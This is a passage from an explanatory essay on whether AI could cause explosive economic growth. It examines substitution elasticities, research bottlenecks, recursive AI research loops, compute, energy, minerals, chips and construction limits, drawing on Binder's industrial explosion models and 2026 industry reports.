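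A published reply to Barnett finds the same effect in a model with two industries. In one version, σ starts at about 10 and remote work starts with 34% of income, as in Barnett's optimistic case, but output levels off at about 2.3 times its starting level. This shows that a high σ in today's data can't rule out a bottleneck after a thousandfold change. The reply doesn't show that the real economy works this way, and other versions of its model allow much larger gains.

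### How coal freed Britain from land

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a new technology can remove the need for an input that seemed irreplaceable. Before the Industrial Revolution, Britain depended on land for nearly everything. Farmland fed people and horses, and woodland supplied much of the fuel. The country couldn't make more land, so land limited how far the economy could grow.

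*Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on what Britain's industrialisation implies for AI, draws on a 2025 paper by the economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson. From 1750 onwards, Britain's population, wages and capital stock all grew quickly, yet land rents stayed nearly flat. If production had still needed land as much as before, land would have become scarcer relative to everything else and rents would have soared. For example, if land received a quarter of all income and labour and capital both doubled, rents would rise about 2.6-fold at an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, and 1.7-fold even at a σ of one.

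The essay's explanation is that steam engines let people use coal in place of wood, animal power and the land that supplied both. An economist who measured σ between land and other inputs in 1750 might well have found a low value. That estimate would have been right for the previous two centuries, when land limited the growth of towns and small-scale industry, but a poor guide to the nineteenth century. Britain also imported cotton and food grown on land elsewhere, so flat rents at home probably overstate how far coal replaced land.

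AI might free growth from labour in the same way, but the essay gives reasons for caution about the comparison. Labour has many more uses than farmland had, and its share of income has not fallen much so far in the 2020s. The economy could still need people to build and run AI systems, do work that complements AI, or provide services that people want more of as they get richer, such as health care.

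Bontadini and colleagues likewise suggest that the σ they estimate could rise above one if AI took over tasks that now need human judgement, or if firms found new ways to combine tasks, as Amazon did in retail. Labour's share could then fall instead of rising.

Estimates from past data are therefore most useful for the early years, while firms still combine tasks much as they do now. Studies mostly put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour between 0.3 and 0.7. At those values, automating a third of GDP would bring a one-time gain of between about 20% and 160%, before displaced workers find other jobs. That range is already wide, and it is of little use for predicting what happens after several decades of invention aimed at whatever is still scarce.

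For that longer period, the essay suggests measuring how much labour AI needs, from chip design and data-centre construction to electricity generation. If AI services made up most of the economy and their whole supply chain needed very little labour, the size of the workforce would no longer limit growth much, even if every earlier estimate of σ had been low. Researchers could estimate labour's share of that supply chain industry by industry from current data, but the essay's author knows of no serious attempt.

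## Can research be automated past its own bottlenecks?

Britain escaped its shortage of land because inventors found ways to use coal instead. If AI made invention much faster, people could ease today's bottlenecks in the same way, with cheaper power stations, better robots or substitutes for scarce minerals. But research has bottlenecks too. Scientists need experiments, instruments and good judgement about what to try next, and AI may not make all of these plentiful.

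### Why ideas get harder to find

Growth economists describe research with an idea production function, an equation that relates technological progress to the amount of research and to the technology people already have. A version that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 is

growth rate of technology = δ·R^λ / A^β,

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one, and it is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, every advance makes the next one more expensive.

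Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that ideas are getting harder to find in fields from farming to semiconductors. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

For the whole economy, their estimates roughly correspond to a λ of 1 and a β of 3. If a country permanently doubles its research effort, technology grows twice as fast at first. But A³ in the denominator also grows faster, so growth falls back towards its old rate as technology approaches a level 26% above where it would otherwise have been. To keep technology growing at 2% a year, research effort has to grow by 6% a year, doubling every 12 years. A human workforce can't keep that up for long, but a growing stock of AI researchers might.

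### How slow steps limit fast ones

A huge increase in AI's research effort may bring a much smaller increase in progress if some steps still require people or equipment. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the task model to a laboratory with a fixed budget. (Benjamin and Charles Jones are different economists, and both worked on the 2019 model with Aghion.) In the model, people can do every research task, and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some of them. In most of the examples, σ between research tasks is 0.5.

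A laboratory might spend $20 million a year on people and $10 million on machines. If the machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, the laboratory would need to spend almost nothing on them. It could then hire 50% more people, and research would speed up 2.25-fold. The speed-up would be smaller if some of the $10 million paid for buildings, centrifuges and electricity. If AI did only half of the machines' tasks, research would speed up at most 1.44-fold.

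Larger gains require AI to take over people's tasks as well. The table applies Benjamin Jones's formula to a laboratory where machines initially do half of the tasks and account for a third of the spending. Each entry is a multiple of the laboratory's original speed.

| Share of their current tasks that people still do | Machines no better than today | Machines 10 times as productive | Machines infinitely productive |
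|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 8.1 | 36 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |
| 0% | 2.25 | 22.5 | no limit |

However productive AI is, it cannot produce a tenfold speed-up until it takes over about half of people's research tasks. If machines become ten times as productive as they are today, AI has to take over about four fifths of those tasks.

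Instruments greatly lower these limits. If half of the machine budget goes to equipment that AI can't improve, the same formula gives a limit of 18 instead of 225 when people keep 10% of their tasks, and a limit of 36 even when they keep none.

The main evidence for a σ of 0.5 comes from Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones's study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found complementarity in all of them, and a σ of about 0.5 in the median field. However, they compared different combinations of people, so their result shows how far a strong researcher can make up for a weak one, which may not be a good guide to how far a fast machine can make up for a slow experiment.

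The multiples in the table also apply only at first, before ideas get harder to find. With a β of 3, a permanent 2.25-fold rise in research effort eventually raises technology by 31%, and a 225-fold rise raises it about sixfold. Modest gains would still matter over a long period. Jones points out that productivity growth of 2.6% a year, instead of 1.8%, would make people about 50 times as rich in 150 years. At 1.8%, they would be about 15 times as rich.

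### When AI research speeds up AI research

In that model, improvements in AI come from outside the laboratory. But if AI does research on AI, each improvement can help produce the next, and research effort can keep growing without more people.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one field makes research in others more productive, and extra output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose, for example, that every 1% improvement in AI leads to a further 0.7% through better research and another 0.4% through higher revenue that pays for chips. Either loop alone would fade out, but together they produce a further 1.1% for every 1%, so each round of improvement is larger than the last.

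Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When they fully automate software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors, simulated growth becomes infinite within six years. The 5% figure is modest, but full automation is a strong assumption because it removes the human bottleneck in software research from the start.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure whether the software loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three numbers:

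return to research × response of research effort to better AI × response of AI to better algorithms.

If the product is above one, AI progress accelerates even without more researchers or chips. They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort were both roughly tripling every year. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. Given these values, the loop sustains itself if one extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

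Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that the company's AI made them about four times as productive. Its models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was still doubtful, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

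The average could hide a recent change, though. If all of the gain had come from the last eight of the sixteen points, the recent figure would be 19% a point, above the threshold. A loop below the threshold can also matter a great deal. At 9% a point, each round of progress leads to another that is a bit more than half as large, so the rounds add up to more than twice the original improvement.

The loop could weaken as AI improves. Research may still need people with "taste", a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Models may need better data as well as better algorithms. Some algorithms help only in very large training runs, so a fixed stock of chips would limit their value. AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. If two necessary steps each use half of the computing power, reducing one step's use to zero would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues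 expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the part AI can't improve holds it back.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that most models combine. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. Both have to improve fast enough for AI progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

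In Tadepalli's main estimate, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain the loop. Capability improves more than three times as fast as it needs to. But the inputs are very uncertain, and both conditions hold in only 49% of simulations that vary them. That figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, so it isn't a probability. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, so AI companies could narrow the dispute considerably by publishing better data on that rate.

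The estimate for capability relies on a strong assumption about how research divides into tasks. METR measures AI's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that AI has a 50% chance of completing. Tadepalli infers from the lengths of 96 of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. If the time horizon doubled every 131 days, as in the main estimate, people's share of research would shrink by about 70% in six months.

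### Whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power

Tadepalli's calculation includes the computing power needed to run automated researchers but not the computing power needed for their experiments. If thinking and experiments are strong complements, a million automated researchers sharing today's chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. If thinking can substitute for experiments, the researchers could design better experiments and run fewer of them.

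*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ between researchers and computing power from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. It measures how much more computing power the firms used per employee in response to wages rising relative to the price of computing. It then repeats the estimate, replacing computing power with the number of experiments a firm could run at the scale of its largest models.

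| Data used | σ between researchers and computing power | σ between researchers and frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two columns have opposite implications. If σ is above one, automated researchers could set off an explosion in software without more chips, provided the returns to research are high enough. If σ is below one, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion would require ideas to become so much easier to find that human researchers could have started it alone, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

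The estimates disagree because computing became cheaper while frontier models became much larger. Suppose the price of a unit of computing power falls from $1 to 10 cents, but a frontier-scale experiment grows from 100 units to 10,000. The experiment then costs $1,000 instead of $100. If we count units of computing, a firm that buys far more computing power per researcher seems to be replacing people with cheap machines, but if we count experiments, it is paying more for something its researchers can't work without.

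Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had data on the split between research and training for only one firm in one year, and they assumed that every firm always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI's experiments used about nine times as much computing power in 2024 as its final training runs. Both estimates could be wrong if the true ratio changed, though using the wrong ratio would not affect them if the true one stayed constant.

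The first estimate is also sensitive to how computing prices are calculated. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a different price calculation lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below one. Even so, a σ of 0.89 would put the ceiling so high that it might not matter for a long time. The experiments bottleneck would also ease if AI became better at predicting the results of large training runs from small ones.

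### What AI companies reported in 2026

AI now does much of the work at AI companies, according to their own figures. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

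That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and outsiders can't easily check such ratings. Tadepalli notes that two Anthropic researchers sorted the company's model research into 378 kinds of task but published only overall shares. Taken at face value, the figures mean the share of work led by people fell by about a quarter in six months, well short of the 70% fall that Tadepalli's assumption implies. The comparison is rough, since staff may not yet let AI lead everything it can.

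Research progress doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the amount of code written. An Anthropic essay cited by Cunningham and colleagues reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But if coding took up 40% of a researcher's time, even writing code instantly would make the researcher only 1.7 times as productive. The essay also compares Claude with human researchers at making research decisions, which is closer to the "taste" that might remain scarce. Claude models from 2025 did better than people half the time, and a newer model did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

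The clearest sign of faster progress is OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. A feedback loop from AI research could produce this pattern, but so could an unusually good idea from a person, and the loss figures alone are not enough to tell which. The acceleration makes the September estimate of a 15% threshold less certain, because Cunningham and colleagues based the return to research on algorithmic progress up to 2024.

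### Mathematics and the laboratory

AI's most impressive research results so far are in mathematics. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to find even slightly better approximate answers than the standard methods give. According to GeekRadar, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces, in December.

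Mathematics is the easiest kind of research to automate because almost every step is thinking. Mathematicians don't need reagents, patients or telescope time. Proof-checking software such as Lean can also verify a formal proof step by step, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches and lose only computing time on the failures. Jones expects enormous speed-ups in fields like this, where AI could eventually do nearly all the tasks, and much smaller ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work.

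AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, replaced laboratory work that could take months or years. But to develop a cancer drug, scientists also have to find the right mutation, learn what the protein does in a living cell, and find a compound that blocks it without harming the patient. They then have to test the compound in cells and animals before any trial in people. If finding the protein's shape took one year of a ten-year project, getting the answer instantly would make the project only 11% faster. Benjamin Jones judges that AlphaFold alone has not sped up drug design very much.

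AI has changed what biologists study. According to the review *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that after AlphaFold2, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to proteins whose structures were already known. Other studies in the review found that AI helps drug discovery most when the drugs are moderately novel and the firm has experts who can recognise false leads.

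Across the natural sciences, researchers who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but the range of topics has narrowed by nearly 5%. Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, and a paper isn't necessarily a discovery. The narrowing could also have an economic cause. *Bridging Distant Ideas* models AI as making ambitious combinations of ideas easier, but also as helping rivals replace each invention sooner. Past a certain point, firms may prefer safer, more incremental projects because they have less time to profit from a breakthrough.

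Robots could ease part of the laboratory bottleneck by running many experiments at once, and better simulations could make some experiments unnecessary. Neither would make cells grow faster or show within a week whether a drug is safe to take for years. AI can choose better experiments, which may save far more time than running the same ones faster, but nobody has measured how much time it saves.

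Rapid progress in only a few fields would also raise overall growth less than it might seem. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck" because slow steps limit each field, and slow fields limit the economy through the Baumol effect. A tenfold rise in overall growth would therefore require AI to speed up research in a large share of fields.

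## Do energy, chips, minerals and construction time bind?

An economy that could build its own workers might grow explosively even if research did not speed up. How fast it grew would depend on how much steel, electricity and factory space each new machine needs and how long everything takes to build. The most explicit calculation of that growth rate is in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a three-part series by Damon Binder, who trained as a physicist and is a senior researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

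### How fast machines could copy themselves

Input-output tables record purchases between industries, such as the electricity and ore that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables record how much equipment each industry owns and how quickly the equipment wears out. Economists can use both to calculate the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces.

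Suppose an economy has only two industries, one that builds machines and one that generates power. Building one machine a year takes one machine in the factory, plus 0.6 of a machine at the power station to supply the factory's electricity. Every 1.6 machines therefore produce one new machine a year, so the stock of machines grows by 62.5% a year. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, growth falls to 52.5%. If power stations also needed twice as much machinery, growth would be 35.5%.

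With many industries, a similar balance has to hold for all of them at once:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is the materials the industries use up, Dx is what they need to replace worn-out equipment and buildings, and gBx is the extra equipment and buildings they need to grow at rate g. Nothing is left for consumers. One mix of industries allows the highest g, which is called the Von Neumann rate.

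No industry in this equation can substitute one input for another, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) is effectively zero. Growth can still be explosive because the economy can make more of every input listed.

Binder's main tables cover 398 US sectors in 2017. The calculation assumes that machines can do all the work and that every sector otherwise keeps its 2017 production methods. It then adds the cost of replacing workers with $30,000 robot bodies for physical jobs and computing power for every job. In this central case, at today's operating hours, output grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.56 a year, so it rises by 75% in a year and doubles in about 1.2 years.

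| What the calculation includes | Growth at today's hours | Doubling time | Growth with round-the-clock staffing | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Plus delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
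| Plus consumption | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Round-the-clock staffing still allows for maintenance, and Binder expects robots to run factories at least that intensively. In the last row, output grows by 26% a year at today's hours and 38% with round-the-clock staffing, even though people consume roughly half of what the economy could otherwise reinvest.

In an economy growing at its maximum rate, machinery would rise from about 1% of output today to 17%, construction from 5% to 20%, and basic metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%. Robots and data centres together would make up only about 2%, so their cost has little effect on growth in the central case.

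The result seems to hold beyond American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser tables for other rich countries, and the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, apart from those for Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data look unreliable. Using other methods, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) tentatively estimate in *The industrial explosion* that robots could double in number in about a year if AI supplied abundant cognitive labour, compared with six years for the most recent actual doubling.

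Binder regards the estimate as conservative because firms designed today's production methods around human workers and their wages. Factories without people would need no offices, for example, and could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. The third part of the series puts the maximum rate at 1 to 2 a year once firms make such changes, though some of its inputs are rough guesses about how far engineers could simplify equipment.

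### Minerals and oil

Rapid growth would force miners to use poorer deposits. Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of machines and buildings would mean mining roughly as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that the poorest ore in use would then contain 0.37% copper, and that each tonne of metal would take 1.4 times as much mining equipment as it does today, or 3.3 times as much in an economy ten times today's size.

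By then the ore would be close to a natural threshold at about 0.1% copper. Below it, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring long before that. It conducts less well, so the cables have to be thicker, but they weigh half as much.

Mining is such a small part of the economy that higher mining costs barely affect the growth rate. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much capital, growth with round-the-clock staffing would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77. Running out of an essential metal would be serious despite mining's small share of the economy, but iron and aluminium, the metals heavy industry uses most, are very abundant. The metals with the scarcest supplies mostly have substitutes, though some perform much worse. Magnets made without rare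 earths, for example, store about a tenth as much energy.

Oil is a more serious problem. People have already extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the economy's capital stock with today's methods would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels and expanding it fivefold would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, which is more than remains. Natural gas and coal would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would severely damage the climate. A reader pointed out that companies already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel. Binder agreed that oil has plenty of substitutes and said that the limit applies only to today's production methods.

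An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would grow more slowly, because most of the alternatives need more capital for each unit of electricity. These are Binder's rates with round-the-clock staffing, before construction delays and consumption:

| Source of energy | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mix, at today's extraction costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Today's mix, with oil and gas five times as capital-intensive | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
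| Wind, at projected 2030 costs | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
| Nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 years |

Binder's summary figures seem too generous. Binder accounts for the switch away from fossil fuels by doubling the capital that mining and drilling need, which lowers growth to 0.70. That is close to the figure for wind but well above those for nuclear power or solar with batteries. Starting from 0.45 instead, with the same delays and consumption, gives growth of roughly 0.2 a year, or a doubling every three and a half years. Binder also accepts a reader's objection that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, so the figure for solar could be even lower. Growth of 0.2 a year is still about ten times today's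 rate, but it leaves much less room for other problems.

The resource estimates come from appendices that Binder wrote with heavy help from AI and describes as less polished than the main text. The broad ranking of minerals and fuels seems more reliable than the exact multiples.

### Construction time and the first doubling

Delays forgo much more output in a fast-growing economy. At a growth rate of 0.79 a year, materials tied up in an unfinished building for two years could have multiplied nearly fivefold elsewhere. If equipment arrives instantly but buildings take time, growth with round-the-clock staffing falls from 0.79 to 0.68 with an average wait of six months, 0.60 with one year, and 0.49 with two years.

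The average wait is only about half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually until just before the building opens. Binder's main case has a six-month wait, which corresponds to a one-year build. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, and nuclear power stations usually take much longer. Construction time can therefore cut growth substantially, but no plausible delay would bring it down to 2%.

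All these rates describe an economy with the ideal mix of industries. The US has far too little heavy industry for that, so the second part of the series models the transition, using a simpler version of the model with 71 sectors. In it, machinery and metal production double within months because they start so small. Power takes the longest to expand because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to grow.

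*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) projects that electricity generation would double about four years after full automation, and again two years later. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Physical goods would become more expensive at first, because investors would bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

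According to *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, China's electricity production grew by an average of 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007, and South Korea's capital stock grew by about 13.2% a year at the peak of its boom. Doubling electricity production in four years requires growth of 19% a year, somewhat faster than China managed. Doubling it again in two years requires 41% a year, which no large economy has come close to, so the first doubling is much more plausible than the second. These precedents are only a rough guide, because neither China nor South Korea could manufacture workers.

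### Robots, chips and the missing workers

Binder's model has no foreign trade. That is correct for the world as a whole, and a single country that could import machinery might start growing sooner than the model predicts. But leaving out trade also hides a difficulty, because the most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to make. The tables group these machines with other chip-making equipment, and the model assumes that American factories could produce more of them at the usual cost.

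The assumed robot price of $30,000 matters less than it seems. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but companies make them in small numbers. Even if robot bodies cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing power, the economy would grow 0.33 a year at today's hours, before accounting for delays and consumption. A robot that works day and night can replace about four people, which can justify a high price. The riskier assumption is that it can do their jobs, since a robot that needed a person's help every hour would be a poor substitute at any price.

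The computing power needed to replace each worker is far less certain. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. At that figure, one $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 people, at $3,300 per person. But the plausible range for the brain spans a factor of 10,000, and Binder's pessimistic case covers only a factor of ten. If the true requirement were a thousand times higher, the hardware would cost $3.3 million per worker. Binder concedes that this would slow growth considerably, but expects the effect to be temporary because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

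This uncertainty also matters to a dispute about chips in the comments on the series. One reader thought doubling advanced chip production every year might be the main obstacle to an industrial explosion. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. The reader answered that this depends on whether extra spending can rapidly expand such a complex industry. Binder admitted not having studied the question in detail and acknowledged that a larger category in the tables might be hiding the problem.

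*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* points to the equipment that chip plants need and the difficulty of finding out why some chips don't work. Each of ASML's most advanced machines costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons. Faults are hard to trace because thousands of production steps interact in ways that engineers don't fully understand. Even a perfect analyst would have to run real wafers through the plant and wait for the results.

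*Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, puts ASML's output at about 70 EUV lithography machines a year, rising by less than 10% a year to about 100 by 2030. The world would then have about 700 machines, enough to make chips for at most 200 gigawatts of AI computing.

A server like Binder's uses about 12 kilowatts, so 200 gigawatts could run about 17 million of them. Using Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to do one person's work, those servers could do the work of about 2 billion people. If each worker needed a hundred times as much computing power, they could replace only about 20 million. Nobody knows the requirement to within a factor of a hundred, so chips might be plentiful enough for the economy's first few doublings or too scarce for the first to begin. In either case, the number of lithography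 machines would have to grow much faster than ASML plans for the economy to keep doubling every year or two.

The largest assumption is that machines already do all the work. Binder argues that a few remaining human tasks would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. That is just over four doublings, which would take about nine years at 2.2 years each. Binder expects AI to learn the remaining tasks by then.

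The argument works only if nearly everyone can do the work left to humans. If only a quarter of people could, production would run short of workers after growing fivefold. The shortage would be worse if the remaining tasks were in mines, power stations and machine factories, because an industrial explosion needs far more of these. Keeping humans as waiters and babysitters wouldn't slow the explosion.

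Binder argues that anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. This overlooks people like Moll and Imas, who expect very capable AI but doubt that firms and customers will respond quickly. Vasco Grilo makes a related point when introducing the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), writing that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

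### What is in short supply now

AI companies are already running into physical limits. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, about double what they use now. AI facilities account for roughly three quarters of the increase. Slow grid connections limit growth, as do shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can support.

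The world as a whole has enough electricity for AI. According to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, the IEA expects total consumption to rise from 28,200 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 33,600 in 2030, with data centres accounting for only about a tenth of the increase. The difficulty is getting hundreds of megawatts to one site within a year or two, because the lines, substations and power stations take longer to build than the data centre.

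Waiting times for equipment are long. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of an IEA report from April 2026, gives waits of two to three years for transformers, five years for gas turbines, and one to two years for high-end memory. New chip plants can also take years to reach volume production. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached that stage in late 2024.

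Some developers try to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas. The same newsletter counts about 70 gigawatts of proposed generators at data centres, but only 5.6 gigawatts are under construction. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* explains that a site with its own gas supply needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, because AI workloads fluctuate and the power must not fail. These generators need turbines, and turbine orders already rose 70% in 2025.

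The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, so a limited supply of electricity doesn't fix the amount of useful work AI can do. People have responded to this efficiency by giving AI much more demanding work, such as generating video or running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question. A power shortage therefore forces companies to choose which uses are worth the electricity.

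### Queues and fixed stocks

A waiting time mostly measures the queue, so a five-year wait for a turbine does not by itself rule out an economy that could double every year or two. Suppose factories can make 100 transformers a year and orders suddenly rise from 100 a year to 200. After two years, the factories have 200 unfilled orders, and a new customer has to wait two years. If new factories then raise capacity to 300 a year, the wait falls at once to eight months, and the queue disappears two years later. Each transformer could have taken three months to make throughout, and Binder's series uses this production time.

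The long-run calculation includes the time it takes to build things but leaves out queues, because it assumes an economy whose industries have already expanded in the right proportions. Today's turbine and transformer factories were built for slow growth in demand, so we would expect shortages of power equipment early in a rapid build-out. In Binder's own transition model, electricity is the last of the key industries to double. Such shortages are therefore weak evidence against fast growth later on, but much better evidence that the first few years would be slow.

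How quickly a queue clears depends on whether manufacturers expect demand to last. Turbine and transformer makers are expanding existing plants but have been cautious about building new plants, which could stand idle for decades if the AI boom ended. Chipmakers seem more willing to take the risk. *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investor newsletter, reports that ASML plans to expand its capacity and TSMC has raised its planned spending. An analyst at the asset manager William Blair says the price of ordinary memory chips doubled or tripled in the first half of 2026, which hurts other buyers but gives manufacturers a strong reason to produce more. The same analyst thinks the shortage is easing too slowly, and the IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

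Patel's account of recent years fits this pattern. Chip packaging was the tightest constraint in 2023, then power and data centres in 2024 and 2025, and memory and processor manufacturing from 2026. Patel expects lithography machines to be next, from about 2028. Investment loosened each constraint enough for another to take its place, and AI computing kept growing. The IEA likewise thinks that bottlenecks make very rapid growth in data centres less likely in the next few years, but that growth could be faster after 2030 as investment relieves them.

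Permits could slow this process, since factories and power lines need them. But neither the IEA's projections nor today's queues can test Binder's main claim, because both concern an economy that still depends on human labour. In the IEA's scenarios, the extra growth from AI raises world energy demand by only 1 to 4% in 2035.

Investment can produce more turbines but not more land, and land is harder to replace than oil or copper. An economy that doubles every year or two would soon need a great deal of land.

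Suppose a square kilometre of solar farm produces 100 gigawatt-hours a year. Supplying all the electricity the world now uses would take about 280,000 square kilometres, a little less than the area of Italy. Supplying a hundred times as much would take nearly a fifth of the world's land. If output doubled every 2.2 years and electricity use grew in step with it, the economy would reach that point in about 15 years. More efficient panels, nuclear power or solar farms at sea could postpone the limit, but each further doubling would need as much new capacity as all the earlier ones combined. Land could therefore end an industrial explosion within a few decades, though only after the economy had become many times larger.

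## Does human checking and judgement stay scarce?

An economy that doubled every two or three years would need someone or something to decide which factories to build, check whether they worked, and pay for the damage when they didn't. Binder's calculation assumes that machines do this along with everything else. Other economists expect human judgement to stay scarce even if machines do nearly all other work.

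"Judgement" can mean choosing what to do, checking whether it was done well, or answering for the result. When a town needs a bridge, the council chooses where to put it, an engineer checks that the design will carry the traffic, and the engineer's firm answers for the damage if the bridge collapses. AI could check designs better than any engineer and still not know whether the residents would prefer a ferry. It would also have no money of its own to pay damages. Evidence that AI is good at one of these jobs is therefore weak evidence that it can do the others.

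### A model in which checking is the last weak link

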